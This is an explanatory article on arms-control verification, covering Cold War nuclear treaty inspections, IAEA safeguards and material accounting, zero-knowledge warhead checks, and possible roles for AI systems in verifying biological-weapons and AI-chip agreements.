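# Using AI to verify and enforce treaties: lessons from nuclear and biological arms control for a global AI safety protocol

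## What does it mean to verify a treaty, and where would an AI system come in?

Treaty verification is how one state judges whether another is keeping an agreement. Governments developed it mainly for nuclear weapons, because rivals would limit their own arsenals only if they could check the other side's. Recent proposals involve artificial intelligence both as a tool for verification and as the subject of agreements. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reads this promise as more a political signal than a technical plan. Researchers have also proposed agreements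 between states on AI development, with checks on the computer chips that the most powerful systems need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will keep more than 100 long-range missiles. One of them photographs the other's bases from satellites and follows its test flights by radar. This is monitoring, the collection of information about what a state does, and it needs no treaty. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, points out that the United States and Russia would run such systems anyway for ordinary intelligence. Analysts study the photographs and count 103 objects that look like missiles. Three of them might be decoys, empty canisters, or missiles that were moved between photographs and counted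 twice. Verification is judging from this evidence whether the other state is keeping to the limit of 100. If it is not, enforcement is the first state's response, which may be to complain in private, impose sanctions, build more missiles of its own or leave the treaty.

Inspectors and analysts usually leave political leaders to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach and how much the breach matters. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains that an inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a finding may depend on evidence that the team never saw. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observes that people tend to agree fairly easily on the content of the evidence but much less easily on its meaning.

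The treaty's wording matters too, because judging compliance requires a rule. In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on the last day of 2012, but they never agreed on which warheads counted. Each side declared its own number, and Woolf concludes that neither could verify the other's, even though both still had inspections and satellite coverage under an earlier treaty.

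Enforcement can fail even when cheating is detected. Woolf recalls that many American analysts opposed treaties with the Soviet Union because they expected Washington to detect cheating but lack the military means or political will to respond. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a survey of ways to find out where exported chips are and who is using them, similarly warns that these methods detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own.

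### The basic tools

A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it has and where. In the missile example, each state might list 60 missiles at one base and 40 at another, which gives the other side numbers to check. If the treaty also confines missiles to the listed bases, a single missile found anywhere else is evidence of a violation, even if nobody has counted the rest. The 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, required both sides to exchange detailed data and to notify each other when missiles moved between declared sites.

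States check a declaration from outside using their national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars and listening equipment. In their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's technical means or hide forces from them. As SIPRI explains, such promises distinguish verification from espionage, against which a state may still use camouflage and deception.

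On-site inspection puts people inside a facility, where they can learn things that a satellite photograph does not show, such as the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone. START let each side make random visits at short notice to count warheads. *Verification and implementation*, a teaching text on arms control, distinguishes baseline inspections, which establish a starting inventory, from routine inspections, which follow a regular schedule, and challenge inspections, which are made on suspicion.

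Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. At a missile base, the host might cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their shape. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also includes managed access in a hypothetical AI agreement between the United States and China, in which a joint technical body compares records of chip use with inventories of chips and requests managed access when the evidence points to cheating.

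Different treaties need different mixtures of verification methods, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) shows how far these vary even within the nuclear field. States that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it on site. To verify bans on nuclear tests, a network of about 300 sensor stations picks up the acoustic waves and airborne particles from an explosion, and analysts work out where it happened.

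### How much detection is enough

No combination of these tools can detect every violation. Woolf writes that no treaty is "100% verifiable", and the United States has never officially required perfect verification. In the 1970s it called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. In the 1980s the Reagan administration also wanted to detect smaller violations, because a government that ignored them would suffer politically. In practice the two standards were similar. Paul Nitze, defending a 1987 missile treaty before the Senate, offered "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not secretly field a militarily meaningful force for any length of time.

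The missile example shows why this is a sensible aim. One missile above a limit of 100 changes almost nothing. A hundred extra missiles would change a great deal, but a state needs time to build them, and it needs factories, transport and trained crews that the other side may notice. What counts is whether the other side can act before the cheating pays off:

time to detect + time to decide and respond < time for the violation to give a decisive advantage

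A state achieves breakout when it moves to a forbidden capability too quickly for others to respond.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to a pause in advanced AI development by two rival countries. In the model, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret programme started two years in would need only 5.74 months. The agreement is worth keeping for both countries while this catch-up time stays above 6.89 months, which it does until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. These figures come from assumed inputs and are not a forecast, but they show how a fixed set of inspectors and sensors can become inadequate without anyone breaking a rule.

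Incomplete detection can still deter. If a state would gain 10 units of advantage from undetected cheating and lose 30 if caught, cheating has an expected value of 10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p, where p is the chance of detection. This becomes negative once p exceeds one in four. If the state expects no penalty, there is no such threshold, however good the satellites are. Concealment also costs money, and Woolf adds that it may leave the cheating state less sure that its hidden weapons would work.

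### Missed violations and false alarms

A monitoring system can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm. SIPRI defines a false alarm as an innocent event that sets off the system much as a violation would.

SIPRI gives the example of throw-weight, the load that a missile can carry. The SALT II treaty of 1979 barred either side from modifying a missile in a way that changed its throw-weight by more than 5 per cent, but the techniques of the time might have identified a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that honest modifications leave throw-weight unchanged, that cheating ones raise it by 10 per cent, and that measurements follow a bell curve centred on the true figure, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The monitoring state has to choose how large a measured increase must be before it raises the alarm.

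| Alarm at a measured increase of | Honest missiles that trigger it | Cheating missiles that escape it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2% | 50% |

With the same instrument, moving the alarm threshold to flag fewer compliant missiles also lets more violating ones through. A better instrument reduces both errors. If the scatter in its measurements were halved, an alarm threshold of 5 per cent would flag about 2 per cent of compliant missiles and miss about 2 per cent of violating ones. Evidence from a second, independent source can have a similar effect.

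The table understates the problem of false alarms, because most states comply most of the time. If 98 of 100 tested missiles comply with the treaty and two do not, an alarm set at 5 per cent will go off for about 16 of the compliant missiles and one or two of the others. Anyone who treats each alarm as proof of a violation will be wrong about nine times in ten.

A missed violation may leave a state unprepared for the weapons it faces. A false alarm may lead it to accuse a partner that was keeping its word, or to abandon a treaty that was working. Ifft recalls Cold War enthusiasts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. Inspectors may also miss a violation because they visited the wrong site or came on the wrong day, so Ifft advises international bodies to be careful about certifying that a state is in compliance, even when they have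 found no evidence against it.

How to balance the errors is a political choice, as the talks on a complete nuclear test ban showed in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed some on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year while Washington asked for seven. These figures came from how much doubt each government would accept and how many foreign visitors it would admit, not from seismologists. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

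O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, used a simple model to argue that a system with more ambiguous output may deter cheating better and raise fewer false alarms. How often a system misses violations and raises false alarms is a better test of it than how clear any single report is.

### Three jobs for an AI system

The most modest job for an AI system is sorting evidence for human analysts. Satellites and other sensors produce far more material than people can study, and SIPRI noted that false alarms are expensive if they are not weeded out early. Its 1985 book already mentioned a computer taught to "think" like a seismologist. Newer systems could search much more varied material. Fluegel suggests scanning public information for hints of covert biological weapons programmes. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, when US officials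 explained Trump's proposal in Geneva in December 2025, they listed uses that included flagging worrying research and monitoring supply chains, which are both sorting tasks. Like any other alarm, an AI sorter has a threshold, and people may never see the material it discards. But analysts can check the original material behind anything it flags, and disagree.

A more ambitious job for an AI system is to examine secret data and report only a verdict. In the missile example, a system in a sealed room might read a factory's complete production records and report only whether the factory was within the limit, so the rival would get its answer without seeing the records. Daley describes the engineering task as separating the compliance signal from the secret, and doubts that anyone has yet shown this can work across a whole agreement against a determined state. A long series of narrow answers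 can still reveal a good deal, such as how often a laboratory runs its experiments. Errors are also harder to correct than in sorting, because the rival cannot check the records behind a verdict it doubts. Before the system ran, the owner would have to be satisfied that it would not leak secrets, and the rival that it would not report a violation as compliance.

The third possible job is deciding on a response or triggering one. An AI system might conclude that a state had broken the missile limit and restore sanctions without waiting for a vote. The nearest existing proposals concern computer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found remote "kill-switches" in four of the eight plans they compared, and they describe chip-level mechanisms that would automate enforcement. None of their categories includes an AI system that makes the decision. Such a system would merge steps that arms control has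 kept apart, because a program would make the judgement that Woolf calls essentially political. A state would then face sanctions over the 16 per cent of honest missiles in the table, which under human review would have taken an analyst an afternoon to check. Trump linked enforcement to an "AI verification system" without explaining which of these jobs the system would do.

AI can also help a state cheat. A government with the same image-reading software as its rival could test camouflage against it until the software no longer detected what was hidden. In an agreement on AI, the technology is both a verification tool and the thing being regulated, and Daley distinguishes the ways a developer might evade a limit on computing power. It could build a hidden cluster of chips, or split one large job among several firms or countries. It could also find a more efficient method and gain the forbidden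 capability while staying under the limit, and even an inspector with perfect instruments would then correctly report that it had complied.

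## How did the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's nuclear weapons?

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missiles with satellites and radar, and agreed only to limits they could check that way. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, let each country's inspectors onto the other's missile bases and up to its factory gates. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit on numbers, because after the deadline a single banned missile proves a violation.

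### One missile from declaration to destruction

The Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, was the weapon that most worried Western Europe. The treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* includes a declaration that lists the coordinates of a base near Postavy, in what is now Belarus, and the nine SS-20s and nine launchers there in November 1987. Both governments updated their figures every six months. Even honest declarations contained mistakes, and in May 1988 the two sides exchanged corrections that included raising an American count of stored missiles from 260 to 266.

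From then on, a missile from Postavy could legally be only at a listed site or in transit between two of them. The Soviet Union had to report each journey within 48 hours after it ended.

American inspectors next had to confirm the starting inventory. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones open to these baseline visits, which ran for 60 days from July 1988. A team of up to ten landed in Moscow and only then named the base it wanted to see. The hosts had to stop missiles from leaving the site within an hour and get the team there within nine. The hosts then handed over a count and a site diagram. For 24 hours the inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. Smaller spaces stayed closed, a form of managed access. Inspectors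 could measure and weigh things, but the hosts took the photographs. Both team leaders signed the report, which recorded any unresolved questions.

Inspectors also needed reference measurements for the SS-20. An American team chose missiles at random at Soviet elimination sites and recorded their length, width, height and weight, which later teams used as their standard. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which hosts chapters of the official history, American teams had carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31 by the end of the 60 days. Together they had recorded 7,681 items.

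The treaty also regulated how missiles could be destroyed. The owner had to give 30 days' notice, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Elimination Schedules*, destruction could not begin until foreign inspectors were present. During the first six months each side could dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s. Soviet crews blew up others at the Kapustin Yar test range and cut up launchers at Sarny, in Ukraine. Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, describes leading the team that watched the first elimination at Kapustin Yar.

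The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 declared SS-20 missiles in May 1991. By then, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors could visit a closed base to confirm that it was empty, and return later at short notice. Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

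Inspectors verified the destruction of missiles, launchers and bases, which are large and hard to replace quickly, but not of the warheads, the smallest and most secret component. The warheads survived, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that either country could adapt them for weapons outside the treaty.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

Destroying old missiles would have achieved little if a factory could secretly make new ones. The Soviet assembly plant at Votkinsk, in the Ural region, had made SS-20s and continued to make the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two were easy to confuse because their first stages, canisters and railcars looked alike. Their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres (2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres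 for the SS-25), but they were sealed inside the canisters.

The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its exits day and night. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. All large shipments had to leave through one gate, with a single road and a single railway line, and the check there went as follows:

1. The Soviet side declared whether an outgoing shipment contained a large missile.
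2. Inspectors weighed and measured the vehicle. If it was too small or too light to carry an SS-20, it left.
3. If the vehicle was large enough but the hosts had declared no missile, inspectors could look inside, and the hosts had to show that any large container held nothing forbidden.
4. If the hosts had declared a missile, inspectors could X-ray its canister to measure the stages. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened.

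The eight openings were a deterrent. Suppose the plant shipped 40 canisters in a year and five of them hid SS-20s. Opening eight at random would have a 69 per cent chance of exposing at least one, even if the X-ray machine had failed completely. Over two years like this, the chance would rise to about 91 per cent.

The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one in this way, but for reciprocity it accepted Soviet inspectors at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for its banned Pershing II missile. Monitoring at both plants lasted until 31 May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that took over the inspection work.

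The most serious dispute was over CargoScan, the X-ray machine. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials objected in early 1990 to its safety procedures, its operating rules and the storage of its magnetic tapes. When a railcar carrying a missile came out on 1 March, the Americans asked to scan it and the Soviet side refused. The railcar sat in a building on the American compound, under constant watch, for more than a week. On 9 March Soviet officials announced that they would remove it without a scan. The American commander used his right to have its canister opened, and later that day two more railcars left without scans.

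Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, and that Washington feared critics would use the dispute against arms agreements still under negotiation. A joint group spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on new operating procedures, and by the end of March the machine was scanning railcars. The dispute was easier to settle than an accusation of hiding missiles because it was about how to run a machine. The Americans also had the right to open canisters, which gave them another way to check during the dispute.

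### Counting neutrons

The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a canister on an SS-25 launcher might contain an SS-20. These bases had no X-ray machine, but a neutron detector outside the canister could help tell the two missiles apart. The plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, and the SS-20 carried three warheads while the SS-25 carried only one.

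The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how American inspectors checked Soviet missiles. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured the radiation from SS-20s and SS-25s at two Soviet bases, and their hosts confirmed the results. At a converted base, inspectors measured each canister from outside and compared the result with these benchmark readings. If the two differed by more than 50 per cent, the hosts had to open the canister; otherwise the missile passed.

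If the benchmark SS-25 gave 100 counts in a fixed time, any reading between 50 and 150 would pass. An SS-20 with three similar warheads would give roughly 300, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart with a crude instrument, which would reveal little about how a warhead works. An SS-20 stripped of two warheads might have given a reading close to an SS-25's, so inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings showed. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, notes that the radiation test was the treaty's only check on nuclear components.

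### What START and New START added

The 1991 START treaty set ceilings on long-range forces, so its inspectors had to count weapons that both sides were allowed to keep, including warheads that satellites cannot see. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* explains that the treaty assigned an agreed number of warheads to each missile or bomber. Fifty missiles of a ten-warhead type counted as 500 warheads, even if some carried only eight. Inspectors then only had to confirm that no missile carried more than its assigned number.

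New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually loaded on each missile. This was more accurate but required more information, so each side declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and inspectors checked a sample. Each bomber, however, counted as one warhead regardless of how many it could carry.

| | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers |
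| Warheads per missile | Fixed number for each type | Number actually loaded |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Permanent monitoring at factories | Yes, for mobile missiles | No |
| Serial numbers in the shared database | Mobile missiles | All missiles and heavy bombers |
| Data from missile test flights | Nearly all tests | No more than five tests a year |

The lower number of inspections under New START is partly misleading. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that one New START inspection could combine tasks that had needed two under START, and that Russia had far fewer sites left to inspect. In ten of the 18 annual inspections, inspectors could count warheads as well as check declared data.

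The treaties called serial numbers "unique identifiers". If a database listed missiles 401 to 409 at a base and inspectors found missile 622 there, the owner would have to explain it. So a country could not simply bring a hidden missile into a declared unit for maintenance or training. The two sides kept the database current by notifying each other of changes. Under New START, each side had to announce a new missile at least 48 hours before it left the factory.

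Critics doubted that this system could replace the monitoring at Votkinsk. Woolf records their objection that Russia supplied the serial numbers itself, so the United States could not be sure that each belonged to only one missile. Inspectors would discover a duplicate number only if they saw both missiles. Defenders replied that Russia was adding just six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and that fifteen years of START had given the United States a good idea of how many existed. Both arguments have merit. The lighter system was reasonable for a small arsenal that the United States already knew well, but it depended on knowledge gathered under the stricter one.

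All three treaties still relied mainly on satellites and kept the protections for them that the two countries had agreed in 1972. For a time, the INF Treaty also let each side ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of missile shelters at a base for long-range mobile missiles, bring the missiles out within six hours and leave them visible until 12 hours after the request. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) found ten clauses protecting such monitoring, all in agreements between two states, in a database of 33 arms control treaties.

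### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

START and New START inspectors also used neutron detectors, mainly to check a host's claim that an object on a missile was not a warhead. A reading no higher than the natural background supported the claim. Sandia National Laboratories designed the New START equipment for this purpose. The two sides negotiated the details of the instrument, and START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission specified the type of detector and a counting time of about 150 seconds. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, tried similar procedures in its *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) for a possible future agreement to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites at military bases.

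Confirming that an object is a warhead is much harder. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need this check, or a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. But the measurements that best identify a warhead also reveal its design. Gamma rays show which isotopes it contains, and a neutron image shows how the material is arranged. The owner wants to keep this information from a rival, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build a bomb, which matters when the inspectors come from many countries.

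An information barrier lets inspectors check a nuclear object without seeing secret measurements. Detectors examine the object and send their data to a computer inside a shielded box, which shows the inspector only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear material, worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to check plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in a secret form.

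The system tested a few agreed attributes, such as whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. If the threshold were two kilograms, containers with three and five kilograms would both show a green light, and the inspector would not learn which held more. The partners developed the technology and a model agreement, but neither government placed any weapons material under the system.

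The owner fears that such a box will leak data, and the inspector fears that a hidden signal could make it show green, so each wants to be the last to examine it. The two sides can build several identical copies, let the inspector choose some at random to take apart, and test the rest on material that is not secret, but these checks may miss a well-hidden flaw. The attributes it checks are also too general, because any large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass, whether or not it had ever been part of a warhead.

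### A zero-knowledge check

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposed a way to verify warheads without recording their secret design at all. It borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The method compares a warhead awaiting dismantlement with a reference warhead. Inspectors might choose the reference at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies.

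A beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes a set of detectors on the far side. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubble counts form a picture of the design. To hide the picture, the owner secretly puts bubbles into every detector beforehand, just enough to bring the expected total to the same number everywhere. Here is an invented example with three detectors and a target of 1,000:

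| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons counted through a real warhead (secret) | 300 | 700 | 450 |
| Bubbles loaded beforehand (secret) | 700 | 300 | 550 |
| Total the inspector sees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for a dummy with material missing in front of B | 1,000 | 1,120 | 1,000 |

With a real warhead, the inspector sees a total of 1,000 neutrons in each detector. The inspector knows this result in advance, so it doesn't reveal that 300, 700 and 450 neutrons came through the warhead to the three detectors. The dummy lets 820 neutrons reach detector B instead of 700, so that detector's total is not 1,000 and the inspector can tell that the warhead is fake.

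Real counts vary by chance. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so an excess of 120 is nearly four times the typical variation. Using more neutrons makes smaller differences detectable.

The scatter could also reveal the secret. If the owner always loaded exactly 700 bubbles into detector A, only the count of 300 neutrons from the beam would vary, by about 17. An inspector who repeated the test could work backwards from the 17 to the 300. The owner therefore varies the number of preloaded bubbles at random, in the same way a neutron count varies, so that every total has a scatter of about 32.

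The owner could still cheat by preparing detectors to suit the dummy, with 180 bubbles in B instead of 300. To prevent this, the owner supplies two sets of detectors that should be equivalent, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. If the set made for the dummy ends up behind the reference warhead, detector B reads only 880. This test catches an owner who rigs one set half the time and an owner who rigs both every time. Over ten rounds with fresh detectors, an owner who rigs one set in each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping every time.

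The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico reported a laboratory demonstration in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They fired neutrons at arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and their bubble detectors could show whether two arrangements matched without recording the pattern. This established that the physics works on simple objects. Inspecting real warheads would also require positioning them very precisely, since a slight tilt changes the counts, and a reference warhead that both sides trusted. The method tests only whether two objects match, so a false reference would make every later comparison worthless.

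### Violations, disputes and the end of the treaties

Baker found no known major failure in the verification systems of INF, START and New START, and concluded that these systems had detected the few known serious attempts to cheat. This record would not include violations that nobody discovered.

The most serious known case came after INF inspections had ended. The treaty banned the missiles permanently but allowed inspections for only 13 years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729, and it had to rely on its own intelligence. Russia answered that the missile's range was less than 500 kilometres, and made its own accusations about American missile-defence launchers in Europe. Over five years of complaints, the United States found no way to reverse what it considered a violation. Atomic Archive's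 *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* dates the American notice of withdrawal to 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

New START broke down over inspections. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty (2023)*, a legal account of the dispute, counts 328 inspections and 25,449 notifications up to February 2023. The two countries agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors away. The United States replied that the exemption was meant for specific problems at specific sites, and that Russian inspectors were free to come. In November, Russia also postponed a meeting of the commission supposed to settle such disputes.

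In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach of New START for refusing inspections and failing to hold a required meeting. Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023) reported that this was the first such American accusation under the treaty. The State Department did not accuse Russia of having too many weapons. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, but without inspections the United States could no longer check whether Russia had added a few more.

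President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine and what he saw as an attempt to defeat Russia strategically. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but in response it withheld its own data and stopped most notifications. The U.S. Department of State (2023) said the United States would still notify Russia of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989.

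In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same, but his offer did not restore inspections. President Trump at first called it a good idea. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*), he rejected an extension and called for a new treaty. The expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty limit for the first time since the 1970s and ended New START's ban on hiding those forces from the other side's satellites.

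## How does the IAEA look for hidden nuclear programmes, and when has it failed?

The IAEA has to check that most of the world's countries have no nuclear weapons, whereas American and Soviet inspectors counted weapons that both governments admitted having. It does this mainly by keeping track of uranium and plutonium. In *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called producing these materials in weapons-usable form the most difficult step in making a bomb.

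### The bargain and the accounts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA monitor all its nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, members with nuclear technology agree to share it for peaceful purposes, and the five agree to work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

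The treaty lets its members enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, the two processes that can yield bomb material, as long as the IAEA can monitor them. A member may even build up a stockpile under inspection and then leave the treaty. Through its checks, called safeguards, the IAEA can warn other governments that material has gone missing, but it cannot stop a state from taking it.

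The operator of each nuclear plant keeps accounts, the government passes them to the IAEA, and inspectors check them by counting, weighing and sampling, much as an auditor checks a bank. The central calculation is the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, it may be stuck inside the equipment, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

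Nuclear material is easy to account for at an ordinary power reactor, because the fuel arrives and leaves in whole assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that handle the material as powder, liquid or gas are much harder to check. The most sensitive are those that enrich uranium, extract plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing) or make new fuel from that plutonium.

Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to measure. An inspector can measure a container of plutonium once, seal it, and on the next visit check only that the seal is intact. Cameras monitor places such as used-fuel pools. They are less useful in the middle of a reprocessing plant, where dissolved plutonium runs through a maze of pipes, valves and tanks behind thick radiation shielding.

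The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb after allowing for waste in manufacturing. It also sets a deadline for each type of material:

| Material | Significant quantity | Detect the loss within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
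| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These goals began as provisional guidelines from an expert advisory group in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The deadlines depend on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates one to three months for plutonium in used fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. For separated plutonium, it estimates only seven to ten days if the material is metal and one to three weeks if it is an oxide. A well-prepared state could therefore finish the parts before the one-month deadline. Critics also consider the quantities too large, since the US Department of Energy has declared that 4 kg of plutonium is enough for a weapon.

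### How much plutonium could go missing

Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. If the annual balance has an uncertainty of 1 per cent, its standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody takes anything, the accounts will often show tens of kilograms too little or too much.

Inspectors have to choose how much material must appear to be missing before they raise an alarm. The IAEA's advisers recommended a false-alarm rate of no more than 5 per cent. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, this puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. To set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time, a real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, or about 263 kg in total, which is nearly 33 significant quantities.

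| Plutonium actually removed in the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

Removing enough plutonium for one bomb would barely change the chance of an alarm. To detect 8 kg reliably from a yearly balance, the plant would have to reduce its uncertainty from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar calculation in 1990 and arrived at 246 kg, as Lyman (2005) recounts in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

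For a time the IAEA used a looser target for large plants, based on what its instruments could detect, but it had dropped this target by 1991. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suspects the change helped hide how poorly the accounts performed. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that conventional accounting could not reliably detect a bomb's worth of missing plutonium at such large plants, but argued that judging safeguards by accounting alone underestimates them.

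### What inspectors add

One remedy is to balance the accounts more often. If Rokkasho processed 160 kg of plutonium a week, an uncertainty of 1 per cent would be 1.6 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. But emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so weekly stocktaking would leave no time to run it. Inspectors instead estimate how much plutonium is in the tanks while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. These estimates are less precise, and *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) cites a total uncertainty of 6 per cent for one such system at Rokkasho. A thief could also take 160 g a week, far too little to trigger a weekly alarm, and have 8 kg after 50 weeks. Statistical tests that look for a run of small losses make this harder, but they still depend on the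 quality of the measurements.

Inspectors also monitor how the plant operates. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the system at Rokkasho, which Johnson helped design as head of the IAEA's project there. Instruments follow the solutions from tank to tank. If one tank loses 500 litres, another should gain 500, so an operator hiding a diversion would have to falsify several readings consistently. The IAEA judged that slightly fewer than 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels mattered for safeguards, and its inspectors watched the operator calibrate the most important ones.

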